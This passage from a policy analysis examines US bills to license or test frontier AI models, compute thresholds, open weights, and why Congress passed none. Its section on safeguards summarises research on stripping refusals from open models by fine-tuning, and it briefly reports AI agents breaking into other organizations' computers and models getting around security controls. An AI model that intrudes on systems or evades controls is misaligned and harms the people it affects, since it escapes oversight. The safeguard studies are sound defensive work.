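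Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a better candidate. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that Musk confirmed in February 2026 that xAI would publish the model, and that the company had trained it on about 200,000 chips. If each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second and training used 40% of that capacity, the cluster would have passed 10^26 operations in about two weeks. But xAI announced Grok 3 in February 2025, and much newer models have used far less computing.

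Some of the best closed models now fall below the threshold too. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a commenter there thought the largest Claude models might still exceed the threshold.

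David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had just given a much higher figure of roughly 10^27 FLOPs for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both figures could be right, since McCandlish was describing only Anthropic's models and believes his company trains more efficiently than its rivals.

If a leading closed model can stay under 10^26, an open model that catches up with it a few months later probably can too. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The small American model is therefore a realistic case, and possibly the most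 common one.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. That would cover Llama 3.1 405B, and also Kimi K3 if Moonshot trained it on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly as many as K2. It would not cover the small American model, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

### How a capable model gets under the threshold

Algorithms can improve quickly. Moonshot reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. After three such improvements, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 6.4 × 10^24, close to the figure for the small American model.

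Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's answers, can save even more, because the larger model has already done the learning that takes the most computing. In January 2025 DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model solved 47% of the problems from a hard high-school mathematics contest after reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's much larger R1.

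Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train the original model. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 10,000 tokens and it trained on them twice, the distillation added about 3 × 10^21, less than a thousandth as much. Mathematics answers are easy to check, so this experiment doesn't prove that the ability to help with a pathogen would transfer equally well. But a company distilling its own model could turn off the refusals first and choose examples from any subject.

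S. 2938 supports only a weak argument for counting some of the larger model's work. The bill defines computing power to include the resources used to "run" AI models, so a court might count the operations the larger model performed while writing the examples. In DeepSeek's case, that would add fewer than 10^21 operations. Many distilled models could cross the threshold only if the larger model's own training counted too, and the bill doesn't clearly include it.

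### The small American model

Under the 2024 framework, S. 5616, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, the company could publish the small American model without telling anyone. The model's biological capability would make no difference, even if the company had found it in testing. An official who learned of the test results could ask the company to wait, but could not require it to under any of these proposals.

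The proposals are even less likely to cover models built for biology. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, published the weights of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is about twenty times the threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had revoked a month earlier, but only about 2% of the order's general threshold. The institute left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data, and nobody has shown that Evo 2 gives real help with a weapon, but a successor of the same size could be more dangerous.

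The FRONTIER Act could stop the release only if the company had distilled the small model from one of its own frontier models that was already under an emergency order. An unrelated company that had collected outputs from the suspended model could probably still publish its own version.

The Act would leave the government freer to use its other powers against small models than against frontier models, for which the House text makes emergency orders the exclusive route. Commerce could still try to apply export controls to the small model, but the exclusion for published software would be a serious obstacle.

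Warner's July bill handles this case best because it defines covered models by capability, but it would give the NSA only three weeks' access and no power to prevent publication. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would probably cover the model too, since the framework has no compute threshold and a 2026 model of this size could easily outperform GPT-4. Whether anyone could stop the release would depend on the oversight body's license conditions.

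### Do safeguards in open models survive fine-tuning?

The large American model refuses questions about pathogens. S. 5616 would require the Under Secretary's rubric to assess whether the model has "sufficient safeguards", so the company's chance of publishing it would depend on whether refusals count as such safeguards.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous it could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The researchers removed the model's refusals, then trained it further on biology tasks with access to a web browser and on hacking challenges. They compared the results with those of other open models and of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "high" risk level in both fields.

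The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3. In biology it was perhaps slightly more capable than other open models, but not by much. OpenAI took this as support for releasing gpt-oss. The safeguards hadn't survived the alteration, so the case for release depended on what the model could do without them. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but its test is much more informative for open weights than counting the original model's refusals.

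None of the bills with a 10^26 threshold would have required this study. OpenAI reported using 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, that is at most 7.6 × 10^24 operations, assuming the chips were never idle.

Researchers have also tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two methods that had resisted fine-tuning in their inventors' tests. Small changes to the test, in some cases just a different random starting point, could defeat them. A regulator should therefore be wary if a developer shows only that its safeguard survived one particular attack.

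Filtering the training data has held up better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing biology documents that could help with weapons from the data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with the older safeguards could.

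The *Deep Ignorance* result is encouraging, but it comes from small models. The formula gives about 2.3 × 10^22 operations for each one, thousands of times below the threshold. A larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from what remains. The test also used only modest fine-tuning, which one leading chip could do in less than a day. A government or a wealthy group could do much more fine-tuning.

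Another weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. OpenAI gave its model a browser in its worst-case test for this reason. Filtering helps against a user who needs the model to remember facts, but less against one who needs it to understand papers they have already found.

The filtering of Evo 2 was less durable. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, October 2025) found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, and that the model showed signs of that knowledge even before fine-tuning. Viruses share many features, so a model can learn something about the missing ones from the ones it has seen. Filtering probably works better for specific written knowledge than for biological patterns that recur throughout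 the data.

### When a safeguards test becomes a capability ceiling

A safeguards test becomes a limit on capability if the evaluator counts only protections that survive an attacker's fine-tuning. Refusals would count for almost nothing, and filtering the training data would count but works by making the model less capable. In either case, an open model could pass only if it couldn't give much help with a weapon after a serious attempt to bring out its abilities.

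S. 5616 would allow the Under Secretary to take this approach but would not require it. The red-teaming standards may address "data curation and processing", so the senators had considered protections built into a model before training. The evaluation must also work for assessing the training data and the weights. The Under Secretary could therefore write one rubric for hosted models that gives credit for refusals and server-side filters, and another for open weights that ignores them. If both kinds of model got the same credit, the large American model might pass because of a safeguard that users could remove within days.

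A middle position is possible, because a safeguard that doesn't stop an attacker may still increase the money and expertise an attack requires. The evaluator could estimate how much of each it would take to restore the dangerous capability, then ask whether someone with those resources would still gain anything from the model. If restoring the capability required a team of specialists who could make the weapon anyway, the safeguard would be good enough. The estimate would need regular review, because the tools for altering a published model improve while the model stays the same.

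A ceiling would probably be much harder on models with cyber capability. A developer can remove virology papers from the training data and keep a model that is useful to most people, but the ability to find software flaws comes largely from being good at programming, so it can't easily be removed. If Commerce applied a strict ceiling to cyberattacks, companies might be unable to publish any excellent coding model above the threshold.

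The small American model could raise the baseline in S. 5616 by itself, because the baseline includes help from models below the threshold. If its developer released it before the large model, anyone could get the same help with a pathogen from it, and the large model would add nothing to the baseline. The Under Secretary might then lose the best reason for prohibiting the large model, and the bill gave nobody the power to stop the small model's release.

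### Would the bills cover a Chinese model?

Chinese open models already have serious cyber capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security patches that hadn't yet reached users. If Z.ai had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, S. 5616 and S. 2938 would probably both have covered it. The hypothetical Chinese model is above that threshold, so the remaining question is whether the bills apply to a company in China.

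S. 5616 covers a model that "is accessible to users in the United States". Its duties apply to any "person" seeking to deploy one, a term the bill doesn't limit to Americans. The bill defines "United States person" and "foreign person" separately. It uses "foreign person" in the rules on checking customers of chip sellers and cloud companies, but it doesn't exempt foreign developers from review.

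S. 2938 instead applies to developers and releases "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", a phrase it borrows from federal gun law. In that law, the phrase includes commerce between any place in a state and any place outside it, which would cover a download from Hangzhou to Ohio but not one from Hangzhou to Berlin.

A Chinese company that blocked American users could argue under S. 2938 that it hadn't meant its model for use in American commerce. But under S. 5616, all that matters is whether Americans can get the model, so a stranger who reposted the file could bring the model within the bill. Punishing the original company for that would be unfair, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid it.

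American courts also presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce doesn't overcome the presumption. The presumption is a bigger problem for S. 2938 than for S. 5616, whose wording at least identifies the Americans it is meant to protect. The government could answer that providing a file to someone in Ohio is an act within the United States, even if the server is in China. That argument is reasonable when a company promotes its model to Americans and weaker when it merely leaves a file online.

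The FRONTIER Act covers an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which raises the same issue. An official would also have to serve any emergency order on the developer, and the bill doesn't explain how to serve a company with no American office. People would probably have copied the weights widely before the official could serve the order.

### The foreign developer, the American host and the fine-tuner

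The Chinese company could owe up to $1 million a day under S. 5616 and at least $1 million a day under S. 2938, but whether it paid would depend on how much property and business it has in the United States. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, has shares listed in New York and data centers in the United States, so American courts have some leverage over it. A smaller laboratory with no American business could ignore the fine. S. 5616 also allows prison sentences for knowingly deploying a prohibited model, but China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

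The company could also refuse to cooperate with the tests. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could demand its code and training data, but the company would have little reason to give them to the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. The department could still download the weights and test them without permission, as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Those tests could warn defenders about a Chinese model, but only after its publication.

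The law would be easier to enforce against an American website that stores the file, but the website has fewer duties. In both Senate bills, deployment is an action by a developer, and hosting a file doesn't by itself make a website a developer under S. 5616. The Attorney General could still ask a court for "appropriate relief", and a judge might order a site to stop helping a company violate a prohibition. S. 2938 also counts someone who "owns" a system for use in commerce as a developer. That might include a cloud company that sells access to its own copy of the Chinese model, but probably not a site that stores other people's files.

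Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could bind an American host working with the Chinese company only after an official had served the order on the company. Congress could fix this by letting the Secretary serve the host directly.

The Commerce Department can already restrict technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used that power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus programs in the United States, but it did not penalize Americans who kept using them. A similar order could probably stop American companies from selling access to a Chinese model. It might not stop free downloads, because the emergency-powers law behind the Commerce rules exempts informational materials, an exemption that helped TikTok defeat restrictions in court in 2020. Hawley's S. 321 would ban importing the model, so an ordinary American who downloaded it would be breaking the law.

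An American who fine-tunes the Chinese model would be the easiest to punish. S. 5616 treats fine-tuners as developers, so a Texas company that posted its own version would have all of a developer's duties, even if it had fine-tuned the model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. S. 2938 would probably cover the company only if its changes were substantial, and the FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't cover it at all.

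If the Under Secretary prohibited the Texas company's version under S. 5616, the company would have to keep it private or risk criminal charges. Americans could still download the original, which lacks the extra safeguards, from China.

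## Why none of the proposals became law

Congress has held no recorded vote, even in committee, on any of the proposals to license or test frontier models. S. 5616 ran out of time. S. 2938 has been pending for more than fourteen months, so its lack of progress has more to do with the people who decide which bills advance: the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, the leaders of both houses and, indirectly, the president. Arguments about open weights had a large effect on executive policy but little visible effect in Congress.

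### How far each proposal got

| Proposal | Last formal action | Furthest point on record |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | None, since it was never a bill | Discussion at a hearing, 12 September 2023 |
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework | None, since it was never a bill | Request for comments by 17 May 2024 |
| S. 5616 | Referral to Senate Commerce, 19 December 2024 | Died in committee, 3 January 2025 |
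| S. 321 | Referral to Senate Judiciary, January 2025 | In committee |
| S. 2938 | Referral to Senate Commerce, 29 September 2025 | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Referral to two House committees, 23 July 2026 | In committee, with a revised text by December |
| Warner's second bill | Request to pass it without a vote, 29 September 2026 | Senate floor, where Cruz objected |

U.S. Senate records list no action on S. 5616 after its referral. As of July 2026, Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2938* still listed referral as the latest action on that bill.

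Neither of the two main bills appears to have had its own hearing, though Blumenthal promoted S. 2938 at a September 2026 hearing on liability for AI agents.

Warner's second bill got furthest, but Cruz's objection meant that no senator had to vote, and nobody knows how many would have supported it.

### Fifteen days for S. 5616

Lack of time is enough to explain why S. 5616 failed in its first Congress. Romney and his colleagues had fifteen days, over Christmas, to get it through the Commerce Committee, both houses and the White House. S. 3312, an AI bill from Thune and Klobuchar, had much broader support and still failed. The committee approved that bill by voice vote on 31 July 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), but did not formally report it to the Senate until 18 December, 140 days later.

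The committee approved several other AI bills that July. *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), from the law firm Mintz, called their passage unlikely because the August recess and the election left little time. The committee had planned to consider some of the bills in May but pulled them from the agenda, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*. None of the committee's four main AI bills became law in that Congress.

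A sponsor can reintroduce a dead bill a few weeks later, but Reed, Moran, King and Hassan, who were all still senators in January 2025, do not appear to have brought S. 5616 back. The reasons are conjecture. Romney's retirement probably contributed, since the bill lost its lead sponsor and one of its two Republicans, and the new president's plan to undo Biden's AI policy may also have discouraged the other four.

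The Take It Down Act, another bill from the July 2024 agenda, shows what can happen when sponsors stay in Congress and hold powerful positions. Cruz and Klobuchar's bill makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It too failed to become law in 2024, but they reintroduced it in January 2025, when Cruz had just become chair of the Commerce Committee. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May. So Congress can pass a law about AI quickly when the harm is familiar, hardly anyone defends the conduct, and the committee chair wants the bill.

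### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

The Senate working group that had received the Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework published its own advice on 15 May 2024, two days before the deadline for comments on the framework. Schumer, who led the four-member group, was also the majority leader, so he could have brought a licensing bill to the floor.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving the U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the roadmap, doesn't recommend licensing. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) point out in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that it doesn't propose any comprehensive AI law. Its most specific request is at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense.

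The group asked Senate committees to develop a framework that "specifies what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". It also asked them to study how different ways of releasing a model affect policy and how closed models differ from fully open ones, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate group’s roadmap is call to action on AI innovation* (2024). The sponsors of the tiered license framework had already given their answers on testing and open models a month earlier.

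According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024), the working group also urged companies to test their own systems and withhold any that failed industry standards. The advice was not binding, and the industry had no agreed standard for when to publish weights.

The group and the framework's sponsors also differed on how to choose which models to regulate. The group preferred to look at what a system can do. In *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier 2024), Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, praised this approach and criticized using computing power as a stand-in for capability. The framework depended on computing power to select models, although its tiers would then have sorted them by risk.

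Schumer said the roadmap was meant to inform the committees, and he hoped they would produce bipartisan bills that the Senate could pass by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) warned that leaving the work to committees would mean delay, and asked for licensing and mandatory assessment before release.

The institute was right about the delay, but it's less clear that the roadmap caused it. The working group had held nine forums, with more than 150 experts, to look for areas of agreement. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) found that IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap while civil society groups mostly disliked it. If the working group's two Democrats and two Republicans had agreed on licensing, they would presumably have recommended it. The roadmap looks more like evidence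 that the Senate hadn't agreed on licensing than the reason it hadn't.

### The Commerce Committee

Both S. 5616 and S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Blumenthal and Hawley had built their case for regulation in a Judiciary subcommittee they led, but they did not lead the committee that received their bill.

The Commerce Committee was willing to approve AI bills in 2024 if they left companies free to decide what to release. The most important was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, into law and had it develop voluntary tests and standards for companies. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, and her Republican cosponsor, Todd Young, both stressed that the standards would be voluntary, according to MeriTalk. The committee approved the bill by voice vote. The Center for AI Policy's *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense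 AI Governance and Innovation* (2024) welcomed it, even though the group wanted binding rules.

Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, thought the bill went too far. He called the institute radical and proposed an amendment to remove it. According to DLA Piper, another of his amendments would have stopped the president from regulating the AI industry without explicit authorization from Congress. The committee rejected both but accepted a few of his other changes. Heilweil reported for FedScoop that Cruz also said companies were using "absurd exaggeration" about AI's dangers to get laws that would favor them.

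Cruz became chair in January 2025, after Republicans won the Senate. He can't be the reason S. 5616 failed, because Cantwell still chaired the committee during the fifteen days the bill was pending. But Cruz was chair when S. 2938 arrived. That bill would make testing compulsory, and he had opposed giving even a voluntary testing institute a basis in law. It is a strong inference that his opposition kept the bill off the agenda, though a chair doesn't have to explain such decisions.

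Chemical Facility Security News wrote that Blackburn's support might be enough to get S. 2938 considered, because she chairs one of the committee's subcommittees. Six months later, the committee had still not marked up the bill.

John Thune, the Senate majority leader since January 2025, also preferred a lighter approach. When the committee approved S. 3312, he said he wanted basic rules that would "limit government intervention", according to *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (Office of Senator John Thune, 2024). The people who controlled the schedule therefore had their own AI bill and little reason to make time for a stricter one.

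### Lobbying

The companies that defended open release spent much more on lobbying than those that favored testing. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, compared with about $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic. But these totals cover everything a company lobbies on, which for Meta also included privacy, competition and children's safety. Companies must disclose which bills they discuss with officials but not how much they spend on each, so the figures can't show what anyone spent to stop S. 5616 or S. 2938.

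Some companies also advocated specifically for open models. In December 2023 Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in the open-weight developer Mistral, campaigned against California's SB 1047 in 2024, partly because it thought the bill might harm open models.

By 2025 the AI industry was putting money into elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Senators up for election almost certainly noticed these sums, but neither main bill has had a vote that could be compared with the donations.

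The best-documented lobbying was in favor of a bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all endorsed it, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Meta published its models' weights while OpenAI, at the time, kept its best models' weights private, but both could support the bill because it required nothing of them.

OpenAI's position has changed more than once. Altman asked for licenses in 2023 and urged a hands-off approach in 2025. On 9 September 2026 the company asked Congress for mandatory rules before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the requests:

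- common protocols for testing and independent assessment;
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents;
- mandatory monitoring for misaligned models, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls;
- tests of a model's alignment that developers must complete before deployment.

Publishers of open weights could complete the tests before release, but they couldn't monitor downloaded copies or notice when a copy got around someone's security. If Congress adopted the requests unchanged, they would suit companies that host their models much better than companies that publish the weights. The requests don't include a rule for open weights, although OpenAI has published open weights itself.

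Congress didn't act on OpenAI's request either, which is evidence that industry opposition alone doesn't explain why these bills haven't passed. It may still be part of the reason, because OpenAI doesn't speak for Meta or for venture investors, and a senator who dislikes regulation can find a company that agrees.

### Executive policy

Two administrations in a row decided not to restrict open weights, each shortly before senators introduced a bill that would have affected open weights.

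The first decision came on 30 July 2024, a day before the Commerce Committee's markup, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report advising against restricting open models for the time being. In Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024), NTIA head Alan Davidson compared open models to open-source software. He said people had once worried about open software too, but openness had made it safer because so many people could find the bugs. ITPro's *Open source AI just got a major seal of approval* quotes a department official who still had safety concerns but thought the report took "a more balanced view".

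Less than five months after the NTIA's report, the sponsors of S. 5616 proposed giving an official in the Commerce Department, which includes the NTIA, the power to prohibit an open release. Opponents could have cited the report against the bill, but the bill died before that debate began. The report would not have settled the question, because the NTIA had looked at the models of 2024 and wanted the government to be ready to act if the evidence changed. S. 5616 would have collected that evidence one model at a time.

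The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models and described the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer". It also called for CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. S. 2938, introduced two months later, is compatible with the plan's position on open models, since a developer that takes part in testing may publish whatever it likes. But it conflicts with the plan's position on testing because it would make the partnership compulsory. A veto like the one in S. 5616 would have conflicted with both positions.

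In 2026 the administration began to control frontier models without a new law. Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary testing before release. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House said on 3 December that six companies, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treats the administration's current approach as licensing in all but name.

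These measures gave opponents of legislation another argument. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Trump wrote in a September post quoted by Roll Call. Hawley saw the same measures as a reason to legislate, because he wanted to make the informal testing permanent.

Trump had a point about hosted models, as Anthropic's withdrawal showed, but the existing powers over open weights are much weaker. Export rules mostly exclude published software, and a small company that never joined the accord or the testing program could publish a dangerous model without breaking any commitment. This is one of the better arguments for a law, but hardly anyone in Congress made it.

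### State laws as the price of a federal one

Several states have passed their own AI laws, and many companies would rather follow one national rule. Republicans who generally oppose regulation have therefore been willing to discuss a federal law if it overrides state laws (preemption). Many Democrats and safety groups would accept preemption only in exchange for strong federal rules, if at all.

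Attempts to preempt state AI laws without strong federal rules have failed. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Blackburn that removed the provision. By November Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass it (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they couldn't get it into the annual defense bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

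The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan attempted a trade. It would have put existing federal AI programs into law and overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Although three years is much less than ten, a safety group complained to Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act kept preemption, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, even though Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

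In the Senate, Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations took the same position in a letter sent to Senate leaders on 16 September. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, so the concern extended beyond specialists in AI risk.

Preemption of state laws is a well-documented obstacle for the bills of 2026, but it explains much less about why the two main Senate bills didn't become law. S. 5616 died before the fight over preemption began. S. 2938 doesn't override state laws, so nobody could oppose it on that ground. But its sponsors also couldn't offer preemption to senators who would accept federal testing only in exchange for it.

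OpenAI has also put pressure on Congress through the states. Stanciuc describes its support for four California bills, two of which the governor had just signed, as part of a strategy the company calls "reverse federalism". States would adopt similar rules until they amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then copy. The strategy works only if Congress hasn't already stopped the states from acting.

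### The argument about China

Opponents of regulation often argue that American limits would help China take the lead in AI. They say people all over the world want open-weight models they can download, run cheaply and adapt. If American companies couldn't publish their best models, these users would choose Chinese ones, and businesses and universities would build on Chinese technology. On this view, the United States would lose influence without becoming safer, because anyone who wanted help with a weapon could use a Chinese model. The AI Action Plan focused on the benefits of open models, describing them as a possible global standard with "geostrategic value".

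The argument against restricting American open models is strongest when a Chinese model with the same dangerous ability is already online. Stopping an American company from publishing its own version would then do the company some harm and protect almost nobody. Chinese open models are good enough that this is common.

Most proposals would have affected very few American open models, since nearly all of those published so far were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. So an American company could have kept competing with China for almost every ordinary use.

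An American open release also helps Chinese companies, because they can download the weights, study them and train their own models on its answers without paying for the original research. Hawley's decoupling bill is based on this worry, so concern about China can lead a senator either to oppose open release or to defend it.

Delay can be useful too. If Chinese open models trail the best American ones by a few months, keeping a dangerous American model private might give defenders that long to repair the software flaws it can find. That benefit disappears if a Chinese company catches up sooner by distilling a hosted American model.

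Finally, China does regulate AI, although Trump wrote in September, in the post that Solender links to, that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. China still produces some of the best open models in the world, so a country can do so while requiring approval for AI services. But the rules are mainly about political content, so they aren't evidence that China would stop a company from publishing a model with weapons capability.

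The argument is therefore a serious objection to a permanent American ban on abilities that anyone can already download, but a poor one to a few weeks of testing. Politicians in Congress, though, have mostly used it against regulation in general. During a 2024 debate on voluntary standards, Cruz warned that over-regulation would let China take the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because America would lose its edge, although none of the proposals would have imposed one.

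### September 2026

For about a week in September 2026, a federal AI law looked possible. AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers that summer, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about the technology they were building. OpenAI made its request on 9 September. The next day, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within about a week.

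By 15 September the negotiators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). On 16 September Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone.

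The people in charge gave their reasons publicly this time, which is better evidence than their silence on the earlier bills. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, cited the short time left and other priorities. Cruz said he wanted to move forward but lacked bipartisan agreement. Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves, and the House was about to leave for six weeks. Trump called the danger a hoax. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that AI regulation wasn't discussed in any depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

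Some Republicans disagreed with the president. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax". But he wanted industry to write the rules first and Congress to put some of them into law afterward, a much weaker approach than giving the government a veto over releases.

On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that there would be no committee action before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said. The same day, Trump signed the accord with the companies, and Cruz blocked Warner's request to pass a different safety bill without a vote. Cruz may have been protecting his negotiations with Klobuchar, or may have thought Warner's standards too strict. Many senators would also object to passing a major bill without debate, whatever its contents.

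Solender points out that Congress tends to pass large bipartisan laws after a crisis, as it did on infrastructure, computer chips and guns in 2021 and 2022. By September 2026, there had been an alarming series of incidents, legislation had sponsors from both parties, and a leading company was asking for rules. But Congress had not agreed on a text, and it was short of time and without the president's support.

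### The lame-duck session

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The old Congress remains in office until then, and Cruz had said that any markup would have to happen during this lame-duck session.

On 19 November a group of House members formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will draft and endorse legislation and hold briefings after serious incidents. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, counted 26 members, seven of them Republicans, and found that number surprising given the White House's opposition to heavy regulation. A caucus can't vote a bill out of committee, so its value depends on whether it can persuade more Republicans to support a particular bill.

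By 4 December, according to Hashim and colleagues, three bills were serious contenders. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which makes it a true licensing bill.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.
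- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would leave most evaluation to private organizations.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Trahan's concession may be why Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act with her, hasn't formally joined the new version, although the two are still talking. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Most of that act would take effect 18 months after enactment, a long wait for a rule on open weights when the best open models trail the closed ones by months.

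All of these bills, and S. 2938, will expire on 3 January unless they become law first. In 2024 lawyers thought AI provisions might survive as part of the annual defense bill, and supporters could try that again. Otherwise they will have to reintroduce the bills in a Congress where Democrats choose the committee chairs. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would be the obvious successor to Cruz. She has said safety standards should cover open-source models, so a bill that needs her committee's approval may have to address those models directly. The 60-vote rule and the president will be the same.

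### The part open weights played

Fear of losing open models does not seem to have been the main obstacle in Congress, because bills that left those models alone moved no faster. S. 2938 would let a developer publish any model it had submitted to testing, and it has spent more than a year in committee. The original FRONTIER Act would have let almost any open release go ahead without permission, and the dispute about it was over state laws. Of the two main bills, S. 5616 contained the stronger power over open weights, but there was no time for a dispute about them to develop.

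The arguments in September 2026 also had little to do with open weights. Barrasso, Cruz, Johnson and Trump didn't mention them when explaining why Congress wouldn't act, and neither did the 20 organizations on the other side that wrote to Senate leaders. The incidents that had caused concern involved OpenAI and Anthropic agents running on the companies' own closed models.

Open weights may still have mattered indirectly. Companies that publish models had a reason to resist any approval system and might have fought S. 5616 hard if it had come closer to passing. Open weights also made drafting harder, because a rule that works for a hosted service can be useless or impossible to follow for a downloaded file. Senators who disagreed about open models could avoid the problem by writing a bill that didn't mention them, as the FRONTIER Act's House sponsors did.

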